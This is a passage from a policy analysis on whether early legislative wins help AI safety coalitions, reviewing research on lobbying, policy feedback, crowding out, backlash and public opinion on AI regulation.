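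*Lobbying and Policy Change* does allow two indirect tests, and neither favours the compounding view. One concerns reputation. Fortune magazine used to publish the Power 25, a list of Washington's most powerful lobbying organisations, based on a survey of legislators, their staff, White House aides and lobbyists. If reputation compounds, these people's opinions should matter most. Baumgartner and colleagues counted the Power 25 groups on each side of each issue and found no relationship between that number and success. The correlation was −0.03 after two years and −0.02 after four.

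Reputation may still help, since powerful groups probably take on harder fights, and on 17 issues they fought each other. Having a Power 25 group was also closely correlated with having more resources in general, so the list partly measures size. But if a reputation for winning were a large advantage, some sign of it should have appeared across 214 sides.

The other test is whether small wins lead to larger ones. In the first two years, 13 issues ended in modest change. None of them reached significant change in the next two years, but 10 of the 68 issues with no change did. Advocates who try to build on small wins would hope for the opposite. With so few cases, though, luck alone would produce a gap like this about one time in seven, and two years is a short time to wait for a second win. A modest result may also be a sign of strong opposition, which would make further change hard whatever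 the advocates did.

One of the modest wins shows how advocates expected the process to work. Health professionals wanted standard insurance to cover hearing tests for infants. In 1999 Congress instead funded 22 grants to states, worth about $150,000 each. A supporter called the federal law "a catalyst for state action" and planned to ask for more federal money, recruit insurers and then press for state laws. Even if this plan worked, Baumgartner and colleagues might have recorded little of it, because they tracked federal policy and some of the progress would have been in the states.

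Other evidence suggests that long-established groups do have an advantage. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) draws on work by the political scientist Martin Gilens to argue that the positions of a small, entrenched top tier of groups affect which policies the government adopts. It also argues that these groups' past successes, most of them in defending existing policy, change how groups behave later. This is a kind of compounding, but it mainly benefits groups that are already satisfied with existing policy.

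### What carries over to a small coalition

A coalition of AI safety groups has no seats in Congress, which are the best predictor of a president's success. It also has no veto and no jobs to hand out. Trump's reputation gave him leverage in 2025 because a Republican who opposed him could lose the next primary. A senator who disappoints a small coalition might lose some useful advice and a few donors. The same record of wins would therefore give a coalition much less leverage than it gives a president.

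The public also knows far less about advocacy groups than about presidents. If Cohen is right that voters notice who wins in Congress, they notice because presidents are constantly in the news. A group's record could influence only the small number of officials, donors and allies who follow the issue. They may know better than the public who did the work, but they can also better judge whether a bill would have passed without the group.

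The findings about allies in government apply more easily to AI safety. In the lobbying data, advocates with committee chairs or senior agency officials on their side had somewhat more success, though the correlations were below 0.2. Citizens' groups had fewer than half as many allies among party leaders and in the White House as businesses did, and they spent an average of about $178,000 on lobbying, compared with about $1 million for businesses. Still, on 16 issues where business alone faced citizens' groups allied with unions or professional associations, business won nine and the coalitions won seven. A first win may therefore help a small coalition most if it leaves a committee chair or an agency willing to work on the next bill.

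Passing a law also gives a coalition the advantages of existing policy, which it previously had to overcome. In the model of Baumgartner and colleagues, when other conditions were typical, challengers had about a 24 percent chance of changing policy within two years if the administration wasn't defending it. Defenders had an 88 percent chance of keeping policy as it was if the administration wasn't attacking it. A coalition that passes a reporting law can expect the better odds when it defends that law, but it becomes a challenger again if it asks for a stricter one.

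The defender's advantage is weakest when the win came from the administration alone. In 1997 the Clinton administration limited the land that mines could use for processing ore and other operations, and environmentalists praised the decision. The mining industry tried to get Congress to reverse it but won only an exemption for one large mine. After George W. Bush took office in 2001, his appointees rescinded it. But Clinton's limits on sulphur in petrol lasted, and Bush officials later extended them to diesel. A new report had shown that cutting sulphur would greatly reduce emissions, and the car makers had sided with the environmentalists.

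## What enacted laws do to later politics

Whether a law lasts depends partly on who comes to rely on it. In a 1935 study of American tariffs, the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote that "new policies create a new politics". A tariff makes some manufacturers richer, which gives them a reason to defend it and the money to do so. Political scientists call this policy feedback, meaning the effect of a policy on later politics through voters, organised interests and government agencies. Feedback is called self-reinforcing if it strengthens support for the policy and self-undermining if it weakens that support.

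An early win could make later ones easier, even if nobody remembers who won it, because the law itself creates allies. The law may also create enemies who are still fighting years later.

In 1993 Paul Pierson distinguished two ways a policy can change how people behave in politics. *Policy Feedback Effects on Mass Publics* (Larsen, 2019) explains that resource effects change people's economic reasons for taking part, while interpretive effects give them information that shapes how they understand politics. A pension can have both effects, because it gives people income they could lose and they can see from the name on the cheque who provides it.

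### How a law gains defenders

The best-known example is the Social Security pension system. Older Americans were once the least politically active age group and are now the most active. *Policy Makes Mass Politics* (Campbell 2012) describes how the pensions helped cause this change. They gave older people money and, by making retirement possible, free time. Because their income now visibly depended on a government programme, older people took more interest in politics and felt more able to affect it. They also had something in common, which let interest groups mobilise them. When politicians later threatened the programme, older people used their new influence to defend it.

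These effects were strongest among older people with low incomes, who depend most on the pension. That makes it more likely that the pension caused the change, since we would otherwise expect richer and healthier retirees to become more active.

People also need to know where a benefit came from. After the Second World War, the GI Bill paid for veterans to go to college, and many who used it felt they owed something back and became more active citizens. By contrast, the Obama administration designed a large middle-class tax cut in 2009 that was nearly invisible. According to EconoFact's *Enacting Lasting Policies in an Era of Gridlock* (2021), polls before the 2010 elections showed that few Americans knew their taxes had fallen.

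A visible programme can also put people off politics. Caseworkers in the main US welfare programme for poor families had so much control over payments that their decisions could seem arbitrary. Campbell reports that recipients came to distrust government in general and took part in politics even less than their low incomes would predict.

Laws can help organisations grow, too. According to EconoFact, no major organisation represented older people before Medicare, the US public health insurance for people over 65. AARP, the lobby for older Americans, gained millions of members by selling them cheap insurance to supplement Medicare.

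Government agencies can defend a law before many people benefit from it. Martha Derthick's 1979 history of Social Security shows that the officials who ran it protected it from cuts during the Second World War, when few people were drawing pensions. They later lobbied Congress and presidents to expand it. Agencies also gain expertise that makes the next law easier to write. In the 1980s, US environmental laws let companies trade permits to pollute, and the officials who learned to run these markets could later help design similar ones for carbon emissions. Congress never created a national carbon market, but EconoFact reports that states with more experience of regulating emissions have been more ready to adopt stronger climate policies.

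Companies may defend a law once they have organised their business around it. American employers began providing health insurance during the Second World War, and the government later subsidised it through the tax code. Campbell cites Jacob Hacker's finding that the interests this created blocked wider health insurance reform for many years.

A first law may get in the way of a better one, because self-reinforcing feedback protects the law that already exists. The United States had an early, corrupt pension system for Civil War veterans, and its reputation helped delay universal pensions for decades. Some of Medicare's sponsors hoped it would lead to public insurance for other groups. Medicare became extremely popular with older people, but Patashnik and Zelizer note in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* that the expansion didn't follow.

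### Medicaid expansion and voting

Social Security recipients differ from other people in many ways besides their pensions, so it is hard to tell what effect the pensions had. A 2012 Supreme Court ruling gave researchers a better test. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 (Obamacare) extended Medicaid, the free public health insurance for people on low incomes, to adults earning less than 138 percent of the poverty line, but the Court let states refuse the extension, and many did. A poor adult in Kentucky became eligible in January 2014, while a similar adult just across the border in Tennessee did not.

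*The Politics of Policy* (Clinton and Sances 2018) compared counties within 100 miles of borders between states that expanded Medicaid and states that did not, before and after the expansion. Other things might also have changed at a state line, so the paper also compared counties where many adults had incomes low enough to qualify with counties where few did. Expansion reduced the share of adults without insurance by about ten percentage points where many qualified and by three or four where few did.

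The table gives their estimates of how much more the expansion raised registration and turnout where many people qualified than where fewer did. The figures are percentage points of the voting-age population, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| | 2014 election | 2016 election |
|---|---|---|
| Voter registration | +2.7 (0.5 to 4.9) | +3.9 (1.7 to 6.1) |
| Turnout | +2.4 (−0.6 to 5.1) | −0.2 (−1.3 to 1.0) |

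Neither measure changed detectably where few people qualified. As a check, Clinton and Sances picked 27 states at random, treated them as the states that had expanded Medicaid, and repeated this 1,000 times. Only 1.4 percent of the random draws produced a registration effect as large as the one they found for 2016.

The rise in registration lasted, but it may be weak evidence of motivation. A 1993 law requires public assistance offices to offer voter registration, so some people probably registered because the form came with their insurance application. The effect on turnout is uncertain even for 2014, and it had disappeared by 2016, even though the new beneficiaries had more reason to vote that year because Donald Trump was campaigning on repealing the Affordable Care Act.

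Clinton and Sances also considered whether opponents of the law had turned out in greater numbers. The increase in participation came where many people qualified, which suggests that beneficiaries were responsible. But their method compares places on either side of a border, so it would not detect a rise in opponents' participation that was equal on both sides.

The effects on opinion were small as well. In *Policy Effects, Partisanship, and Elections*, Sances and Clinton analysed nearly 300,000 survey responses and found that Medicaid expansion made people 1.5 percentage points more positive about the Affordable Care Act and 2.2 points less likely to support repeal. The Russell Sage Foundation's summary of their research reports that only political independents changed their opinion. The effect was weaker in states with Republican governors, who may have hidden the programme's connection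 to the law.

Pacific Standard's *How Medicaid Expansion Could Improve Political Participation* describes a similar short-term rise in participation after Oregon expanded Medicaid. So a benefit worth thousands of dollars a year to each user raised turnout by a few points at most, for one election. The Affordable Care Act still narrowly survived the 2017 Republican repeal attempt. Governors and hospitals that had come to depend on the federal money may have done more to save it than the votes of the people it insured.

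### Evidence across many laws

Larsen collected 65 published studies of how policies affect the public's attitudes and participation, containing 578 estimates. More than half of the estimates for which Larsen could calculate a test statistic were not statistically significant. Larsen could put 94 estimates on a common scale. Across these, when a policy measure changed by one standard deviation, the outcome changed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations. The largest effect was 0.73.

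On the same scale, effects on participation were about 0.1 larger than effects on political attitudes. Campbell had reached a similar conclusion from reading the literature. For instance, most of the public wanted the time limits and work requirements that Congress imposed on welfare in 1996, but afterwards people thought no better of the programme, its recipients or the Democrats. Campbell suggests that many Americans may not have known about the change, and that loyalties such as party membership are hard to shift with any single law.

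Most of the studies Larsen reviewed used data from a single point in time, which is a poor way to study a process that may take decades. All of them were also published, and journals tend to prefer positive results, so the true average could be lower than 0.13.

The compounding view holds only if a law changes people or organisations and they in turn change a later law. Hong and Mei reviewed 183 articles on policy feedback for the *Review of Policy Research* and found that more than half didn't address this full loop. Clinton and Sances, for example, showed that Medicaid expansion affected voter registration, but not that the extra registered voters affected any later decision about Medicaid. Much of the research therefore supports the first step but leaves the second as a plausible guess.

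Hacker and Pierson argued in 2019 that most research on policy feedback studies voters, who often have little say in whether a law survives. Organised interests may matter more, but researchers know less about how laws affect them.

### Why some laws don't take hold

Patashnik and Zelizer argued in 2013 that the power of laws to remake politics is "contingent, conditional, and contested". They were writing about Obama's two largest legislative wins, the Affordable Care Act and the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis. Both had powerful opponents and needed years of further work by agencies, and ordinary Americans couldn't yet see many of the benefits.

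After a law passes, opponents can repeal it, underfund the agency that enforces it, or pass another law that makes it pointless. They can also weaken it before it passes, because the losing side in Congress often gets some of its preferences into the final text. Some reforms are undone even when the same party stays in power. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many special tax breaks under Ronald Reagan, but his vice president, George H. W. Bush, pushed for new ones after becoming president.

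Laws also seem more likely to keep their original form if one party held both Congress and the presidency when they passed, according to research by Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan that Patashnik and Zelizer cite. That is discouraging for any federal AI law passed in 2027 or 2028, when the newly elected Democratic Senate and a Republican president would both have to agree to it. But the Affordable Care Act, which passed without a single Republican vote, faced a decade of repeal attempts. One-party laws may last because the losing party lacks the votes to change them, even though it keeps trying.

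Hacker and Pierson think polarisation has changed how feedback works. When the parties compete closely and disagree about most things, the party out of power gains by attacking any major new law. That party's voters may then dislike the law even if it helps them. In the decades after the Second World War, when Social Security and Medicare grew, many Republican politicians accepted a large role for the federal government. Much of the theory rests on laws from that period, so it may overstate what a new law can do now.

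Even generous and visible benefits may not last. In March 2021 the Biden administration's American Rescue Plan gave most families with children a temporary monthly payment. EconoFact inferred that the payment's advocates expected it to become popular enough for Congress to renew it. Congress let the payments end that December. Daniel Galvin and Chloe Thurston had argued in 2017 that Democrats relied too heavily on their policies to win supporters and neglected building up their party. Advocates of AI rules could make the same mistake if they relied on a law to win supporters instead of organising them.

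Laws can also lose support because of their effects. Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver argued in 2015 that a policy can undo itself by causing losses that nobody expected when it passed. For instance, a pension scheme may become so expensive as the population ages that employers who once tolerated it start to campaign against it. A law can also gain support for years before the losses it causes begin to erode that support.

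An AI law might have this problem if it defined the most dangerous models by the amount of computing used to train them. As computing got cheaper, the definition would cover more companies, including some whose models were no longer remarkable. Those companies would have a good reason to oppose the law, and its original supporters might agree with them.

### Which laws provoke organised opposition

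A law can lose a government votes even when the public overwhelmingly supports it. Ontario's Liberal government had promised to phase out coal power, and in 2009 it passed the Green Energy Act. The act expanded a scheme that guaranteed a price for power from wind turbines and other renewable energy projects. In a 2010 poll, 90 percent of Ontarians supported wind energy in their region. But the act took away local control over planning, and more than 50 groups formed to fight the turbines.

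In *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy*, Stokes (2015) used the scheme as a natural experiment, in which events outside a researcher's control assign a policy almost at random. Developers chose windy sites where they could get land, and communities couldn't refuse. Stokes compared how voting changed over time in precincts with and without turbines. Stokes also used wind speed to predict where turbines would go, assuming that wind has little to do with how people would otherwise vote.

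Where developers had built or proposed a turbine, the Liberals' share of the vote fell by 4 to 10 percent compared with similar precincts. The effect extended about 3 kilometres from the turbines. Most of the loss came from existing voters who switched parties. The national Liberal Party, which had no control over the policy, lost little in the same places, so voters seem to have blamed the party responsible.

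Stokes estimates that the Liberals lost 6,050 votes in the 2011 election because of turbines. That is a small number for a whole province, but the party fell one seat short of a majority, and newspapers blamed rural anger over wind power. The government then effectively stopped approving new turbines. Angry opponents in a few places had more influence than the 90 percent who liked wind power, because the opponents cared enough to vote on the issue and most supporters didn't.

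The scheme had also paid large sums to clean energy producers, who could have been expected to defend it. *Self reinforcing and self undermining feedbacks in subnational climate policy implementation* (Hoffmann 2020) lists it among policies that gave companies direct benefits but still failed to create a strong coalition. But such backlash isn't inevitable. In the United States, new wind turbines appear to have won votes for Democratic candidates for Congress.

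In *Countermobilization*, Patashnik (2023) tries to explain which policies provoke a backlash. In this theory, a group needs a motive, the means to organise and an opportunity. The motive is usually that the policy imposes a loss on the group, helps people it considers undeserving or threatens something it values. The means are resources such as money and political knowledge. The opportunity usually comes from politicians or other groups who expect to gain by taking up the group's complaint.

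In an interview for Trending Globally's *How backlash came to define American politics* (2024), Patashnik applied this to the Affordable Care Act. The law fined people who didn't buy health insurance, taxed expensive insurance plans and medical devices, and led insurers to cancel some existing plans. It also reduced what Medicare paid doctors and hospitals, which made older people fear for their care. Doctors and older people were already well organised, and every Republican in Congress had voted against the law. In 2010 Republicans gained more than 60 House seats. They later removed some of the least popular parts of the law, but their attempts to repeal the rest also provoked a backlash.

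This case can support both views of political influence. The Democrats lost the House, which ended their chance of passing other large laws for years, but the law's main benefits survived. Someone who values the law highly might accept that result, but an AI safety group that saw its first law as a way to get a better one probably wouldn't.

Patashnik also searched the *New York Times* from 1960 to 2019 and found more than 2,000 articles about backlash. In the 1960s most of them concerned civil rights, but by the 2010s they covered nearly every area of domestic policy. Some of this change may be due to journalists using the word more freely. The book also studies several policies that provoked little reaction, including the government's rescue of failed savings banks and the return of welfare benefits to people with drug convictions. These cases make the theory more convincing, though they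 are too few to show how often a given kind of law causes a backlash.

In a review of *Countermobilization*, SoRelle (2025) questions whether the book defines backlash too broadly. Political scientists have long expected groups to lobby against laws that cost them money, so SoRelle suggests reserving the word for reactions to a loss of status. If AI companies oppose a safety law because it is expensive, advocates may be able to reduce the opposition by making compliance cheaper. But cheaper compliance will make little difference if the law comes to stand for one party or set of values.

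### Who would defend an AI safety rule?

Nobody has measured how an AI safety law affects politics over many years, so any answer must be inferred from laws on pensions, health care, banking and energy. Most of the laws that gained strong defenders paid people or gave them a service. The main benefit of a safety rule is a disaster that doesn't happen, and nobody can know that they would have been among its victims.

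Even if a rule worked, people could learn little about its benefits from a decade without a disaster, while companies would see their costs every month. Suppose the chance of a serious AI disaster is 2 percent a year, and a rule may or may not halve it. The chance of ten years without a disaster is about 90 percent if the rule works and 82 percent if it does nothing. Someone who started out 50 percent confident that the rule works should be only about 53 percent confident after ten years without a disaster. If a disaster did happen in that time, their confidence should fall to about 34 percent.

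Dodd-Frank is probably the closest parallel among these laws, because much of it aimed to prevent another financial crisis. In 2018 Congress, with votes from both parties, freed many mid-sized banks from the act's strictest rules but left most of the law in force. By then the crisis was ten years past, and the banks could describe exactly what the rules cost them.

The companies that train the most capable AI models would meet all of Patashnik's conditions if a rule were expensive. They are few and rich, and they already employ lobbyists. But unlike the losses of Ontario's rural voters, theirs aren't concentrated in places where thousands of people might change their vote, which helps the rule's supporters. The companies would have to exert influence through money, expertise and warnings about jobs or competition with China.

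An AI safety rule would therefore need defenders who have some other reason to care about it. An agency is the most promising defender, since its staff would know about dangers the public never heard of. Social Security's administrators defended their programme before it had many beneficiaries, and AI regulators might do the same. But a new president could replace the agency's leaders, and Congress could cut its budget. A small office inside a larger department would be especially easy to weaken.

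If the law required outside audits, auditing firms would probably defend that requirement, because they would lose business if Congress repealed the law. They might care less about how strict the audits were, particularly if the AI companies chose and paid the auditors.

Compliance staff at the AI companies would also depend on the law for their jobs. They could hardly campaign against their employers, but they could make the law less of a burden by turning its requirements into routine. Managers who no longer noticed the burden would have less reason to fight the law.

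AI companies themselves might come to defend a safety law if most of the cost of complying came at the start. Suppose a company has spent $20 million on a testing system and pays $2 million a year to run it. Repeal would save it only the $2 million a year and would let a new competitor avoid the $20 million, so the company might reasonably prefer to keep the law. If complying instead cost $22 million every year, the company would gain far more from repeal. Even a company that wanted to keep the existing law could oppose a stricter one, as the interests built around employers' health insurance did.

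Whistleblowers are too few to be a constituency, but they could make a law's benefits more visible. If an employee revealed that a required test had stopped a company from releasing a dangerous model, the public would have a specific reason to value the rule. Laws that make companies report near misses could provide such examples more regularly. The reports might also frighten people or embarrass the companies, so advocates could not be sure that each one would build support.

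The first laws that are easiest to pass may create few of these defenders. A law that only requires companies to publish what they already do costs them almost nothing, so few would organise against it. But it would give auditors no work and an agency little to enforce, so hardly anyone would lose a job or an investment if Congress later replaced it with a weaker law.

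## Experiments on small steps and backlash

If support for a strict law falls after a mild one passes, the mild law may have caused the drop, or voters may have lost interest for another reason. Researchers can separate these explanations with an experiment in which they tell a randomly chosen group about the mild law, then ask everyone about the strict one. In a large enough sample, the groups differ little except in what they heard, so a gap between their answers probably comes from hearing about the mild law.

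In the model of a single campaign, these experiments are evidence about how one small win changes *p*, the chance of winning something larger. Most of them test whether a small win does harm. Some test for crowding out, where a small measure lowers support for a larger one, and others test for opinion backlash, where a gain for one side makes the public more hostile to that side.

### A cheap measure and a carbon tax

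In 2019 David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published six US experiments on whether a mild climate policy weakens support for a strong one. The mild policy was a "nudge", which steers people without limiting their choices. It would require large electricity companies to enroll customers in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. The strong policy was a tax of $40 per ton of carbon emissions.

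Participants imagined they were policymakers. In the first experiment, some could only accept or reject the tax, while the others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. The tax was supported by 70 percent of the first group but only 55 percent of the second. Since the second group could have chosen both, the gap suggests that offering the nudge reduced support for the tax.

Later experiments used a harsher description of the tax, covered a different policy area, or had people decide on the two measures in a fixed order. The table shows support for the larger measure. An asterisk marks a gap that is not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

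| Larger measure | Smaller measure | People in the experiment | Support when the larger measure was alone or first | Support when the smaller one was alongside or first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax | Green energy default | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| Carbon tax | Green energy default | 800 | 72% | 63%* |
| Carbon tax, costs stressed | Green energy default | same 800 | 46% | 38%* |
| Carbon tax, costs stressed | Green energy default | 802 | 45% | 26% |
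| Carbon tax, costs stressed | Pension default | same 802 | 44% | 44%* |
| Carbon tax | Green energy default | 1,208 | 61% | 43% |
| Higher Social Security tax | Pension default | same 1,208 | 59% | 41% |
| Carbon tax | Green energy default | 641 policy graduates | 76% | 59% |
| Higher Social Security tax | Pension default | same 641 | 64% | 54%* |
| Carbon tax | Green energy default | 757 | 70% | 60%* |

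The pension default left support for the carbon tax unchanged, so people weren't simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. The smaller measure reduced support for the tax only when it addressed the same problem. The effect also appeared among the 641 graduates of a public policy school, just over half of whom had held jobs that involved public policy.

Support for the green default averaged 86 percent whether people considered it before the tax, after it or together with it. On this evidence, asking for the large measure first does not reduce support for the small one.

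Participants generally rated the default at least as effective as the tax, although it would do much less to cut emissions. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein suspect that people exaggerate what a cheap measure can do because they want to avoid paying for an expensive one. In the last experiment, support for the tax was 72 percent among participants who were told how little the default would achieve, compared with 60 percent among those who considered the default without this information. Telling people that the tax could pay for cuts in other taxes worked equally well. Neither message noticeably changed support for the default.

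To prevent crowding out, advocates of AI regulation have to tell people how much their first law leaves undone. This takes little effort but is awkward, because Hubinger wants wins that make a group look effective, which gives the group a reason to describe the law as a major achievement.

### Steps that people take themselves

Seth Werfel's 2017 experiments in Japan drew on the energy saving that many households had done after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. In surveys of more than 14,000 people, Werfel randomly chose some to report their own energy-saving actions before giving their views on policy. These people were less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions, and the effect was larger among those who had done more. Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions* describes the result as a conflict between home measures and national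 ones.

Werfel could not randomly assign the energy saving, which had already happened, so the experiment measures the effect of being reminded of it. A climate campaign that congratulates people on their recycling might have this effect, but recycling might not have it if nobody mentions it.

A New Zealand experiment produced a similar result. Landcare Research's *Crowding out* surveyed 1,846 owners of small rural properties and gave some of them information about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste. The information lowered support for climate policy in agriculture, and was more likely to do that than to lower support for protecting biodiversity. As with the pension default, people seem to feel they have done enough about one particular problem.

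*Moderating spillover*, the main evidence on the other side, found that thinking about one's own sustainable behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy and can increase it. Support dropped only when individuals, rather than industry, bore the policy's costs. This is encouraging for AI safety rules, whose direct costs fall on a few companies. People may oppose a carbon tax partly because they have already made sacrifices at home, but they have no similar reason to oppose a testing requirement for AI developers.

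How advocates describe a first step may also matter. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, recommends presenting each action as a step towards a higher goal. Supporters of an AI reporting law could publicly state what they want to follow it, though this would also help opponents prepare.

### Promises by companies

The experiments closest to AI policy are about companies that regulate themselves. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, argued that companies can use modest voluntary measures to head off strict laws. They tested this on American voters, activists recruited with help from the bird conservation group Audubon, and government officials. All three groups became less supportive of strict environmental rules when companies made fairly modest voluntary efforts.

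In Malhotra (2019), researchers asked people how much they supported a strict measure, such as a ban on plastic food packaging, then described a voluntary alternative and asked again. The alternative was either deep (70 percent recycled content in the plastic) or shallow (30 percent), and either broad (every company taking part) or narrow (only half of them).

To see what the changes in opinion might mean for policy, the researchers simulated the contest over regulation. With no voluntary action by companies, supporters of regulation dominated in 68 percent of simulated contests. That fell to 4 percent when companies acted broadly and deeply, and to 16 percent when they acted broadly but shallowly. Shallow action by a whole industry therefore achieved about four fifths of the reduction that deep action did. These percentages don't measure how many people changed their minds. Because participants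 were asked the same question twice, some may have changed their answers because they thought the researchers expected it.

In 2022, Hubinger proposed a commitment on deceptive alignment that would have covered most of the best-known developers. That is close to the broad voluntary action that lowered demand for law most in these experiments. But the commitment didn't have to be public, and it could hardly reduce demand for law among voters and officials who never heard of it. A public commitment would do more for an advocate's reputation, but it may also do more to make a law look unnecessary.

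Critics can make such promises less convincing. In a survey experiment with 2,112 Swiss voters, Kolcava found that accusing companies of greenwashing (making their products or conduct look greener than they are) lowered people's belief that self-regulation works. This might restore some demand for law, but people who lose faith in companies may also have little faith in regulators.

### Small requests and larger ones

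Older research in psychology suggests that small steps can help. In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser reported an experiment in California in which a stranger asked residents to put a large, ugly sign saying "Drive Carefully" on their front lawns. Only 17 percent of those who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76 percent of those who had already agreed to display a small sign about safe driving. Nearly half of those who had only signed a petition to keep California beautiful also agreed to the big sign. Psychologists call making a small request first the "foot in the door" technique. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who do a small favour come to see themselves as people who help good causes.

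Later results were much less impressive. A 1983 meta-analysis by Arthur Beaman and colleagues, which statistically combined the results of many studies, found a small average effect. Nearly half of the studies found no effect or the opposite effect. Jerry Burger's 1999 review found that the results depend heavily on how the requests are made. For example, the technique can backfire when the same person returns immediately with a bigger request.

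These experiments fit legislators better than voters, because legislators personally agree to something when they vote for a bill. A legislator who has sponsored an AI reporting law may start to think of AI safety as one of their issues and be more willing to sponsor the next bill. They may also feel they have done their share, as Werfel's respondents seem to have felt. Burger's finding suggests waiting a while before asking again, or having a different group ask.

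The results of the experiments on crowding out and foot in the door conflict less than they seem to. People can take a first step as a sign that they care about a goal, which should make them want to do more, or as a sign that they are close to reaching it, which should make them want to stop. A small lawn sign obviously doesn't solve dangerous driving, but a law called the AI Safety Act might leave people thinking that the government had dealt with AI safety.

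### A search for opinion backlash

In 2013, as the US Supreme Court prepared to rule on two same-sex marriage cases, commentators warned that a victory could turn the public against gay people. Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2013), in *Should we fear opinion backlash on gay marriage*, note that even Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a prominent liberal, had similar worries when discussing abortion. For decades, people had invoked backlash to tell disadvantaged groups not to press their claims.

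Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2016), in *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes*, looked for this backlash in several ways and did not find it. In an online experiment, they had some people read about policies that favoured gay men and lesbians. A backlash would have led these people to express more negative attitudes than those who didn't read about the policies. The researchers also used natural experiments based on real decisions about marriage, where a backlash would have appeared as a drop in support after the decision.

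A before-and-after comparison could miss a small backlash, because American opinion was becoming more favourable to same-sex marriage anyway. The online experiment didn't have this problem, since both groups answered at the same time.

Averages can also hide a backlash among a minority. Suppose one person in ten became 20 percentage points less likely to support gay rights, and nobody else changed. Average support would fall by only 2 points. An experiment with 1,000 people in each group has a margin of error of about 4 points, so it would probably miss the change. If the researchers looked only at that tenth, they would have about 100 people in each group and a margin of about 14 points, so they would probably detect the 20-point fall.

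Bishin and colleagues therefore examined the people most likely to react. Attitudes didn't change significantly in the public as a whole, in groups that had opposed the rulings, or in people whose psychological traits made a reaction more likely, according to UCI News' *Political science study co-authored by UCI debunks idea of public opinion backlash*. *Granting gay rights does not lead to public opinion backlash* (Bishin, 2016) reaches the same conclusion about evangelicals.

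Charles Anthony Smith, one of the researchers, concluded that disadvantaged groups should demand their rights "without hesitation". That goes further than the opinion data can justify, because opponents can organise without any change in average opinion. The same researchers later made this point in *Elite Mobilization* (Bishin, Hayes and colleagues, 2020). They tried to explain why the media described a fierce backlash when research found no change in public opinion, and attributed the opposition to political elites who mobilised against gay rights.

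This is somewhat reassuring for AI safety advocates who fear angry voters. But many people already had firm views about gay rights long before 2013, while fewer have firm views about how to regulate AI, so a first AI law could change more minds in either direction. The experiments also didn't cover companies and their allies, whose opposition worries safety advocates most.

### Experiments on AI regulation

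Nobody seems to have run the most relevant experiment, in which researchers would tell some people about an AI company's safety pledge or a modest AI law, tell others nothing, and then ask everyone for their views on stronger rules. Researchers have published several experiments and surveys on AI regulation since 2025, and a few are indirectly relevant.

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed 2,142 Americans messages about AI's effect on the environment. Positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for government subsidies. A safety pledge is also a kind of good news about AI, so it might have a similar effect. But the positive messages were about AI's benefits, not about whether anyone is already controlling its risks.

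Some survey evidence makes crowding out look plausible. Using American data from 2023, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that trust in AI companies no longer predicted views on stronger regulation after accounting for how risky people thought AI was. Trust may therefore matter mainly by making AI seem safer. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that people's judgements of existing EU regulation were among the best predictors of support for legal requirements for AI. If a first law convinced people that existing rules were adequate, their demand for more might fall. But neither result comes from a randomized experiment, and people who already dislike regulation may be quicker to call existing rules adequate.

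Other evidence suggests that pledges alone won't satisfy the public. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in which people in seven countries judged hypothetical regulations with randomly varied features. On average they preferred safety to innovation and government authority to private authority, although for AI in the workplace they had no clear preference about who should be in charge. A 2026 poll by the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65 percent of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. By then, leading AI companies had been publishing their own safety policies for about three years, but most people have probably never heard of them, so the poll can't show what would happen if the policies became well known.

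### Party labels

A first law can also harm a cause by linking it to one party. *How new issues become polarized* studied American legislators during the early years of AI policy and found broad support from both parties, even for more controversial kinds of regulation. It attributes this partly to the lack of established party positions and settled coalitions. A big fight over an early bill could create those positions and coalitions.

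The public was still fairly united in 2026. In the Annenberg poll, 53 percent of Republicans and 77 percent of Democrats said the government had done too little. But *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians in which beliefs about AI's economic effects already lined up with political preferences. Republicans and Democrats have also grown further apart in their views of OpenAI. Axios (2026) reports that its reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher by May 2026. Anthropic's gap was still only 1 point, even though it had quarrelled publicly with the Trump administration that year.

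No published experiment appears to show directly whether party endorsements polarise opinion on AI safety rules. Experiments on other subjects give mixed results. When researchers showed 12,177 Americans real news articles about political proposals, with the party cues either left in or removed, the cues had mostly modest effects, whereas earlier experiments with artificial articles had often found larger ones. Tappin and Mckay (2026) note in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* that the influence of such cues varies enormously between contexts.

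Officials may be more partisan than voters. *Concede or Resist?* reports two experiments with more than 1,000 local officials on state preemption, in which a state overrides its cities and counties. The officials were substantially more opposed to preemption, and more willing to resist it, when the other party ran the state. If members of Congress think the same way about federal preemption of state AI laws, their views may depend as much on who controls the White House as on what the preemption law says.

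Making AI a political fight might not even energise its critics. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, recording both their opinions and whether they signed online petitions. They concluded that politicising AI reduces its potential to mobilise people. This matters for advocates who hope a prominent fight will bring them many supporters, because signing a petition is closer to political action than answering a survey.

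### What a five-minute survey misses

Most participants in the carbon tax experiments spent about five minutes on a survey that paid 50 cents. They decided on the small measure and the large one at nearly the same time. In politics, years may pass between the two, and by then people may have seen that the first measure achieved little and that they need a stronger one. This could remove crowding out, as the same correction did in the last of those experiments. But the delay could also make crowding out worse if officials keep announcing that the first law is working.

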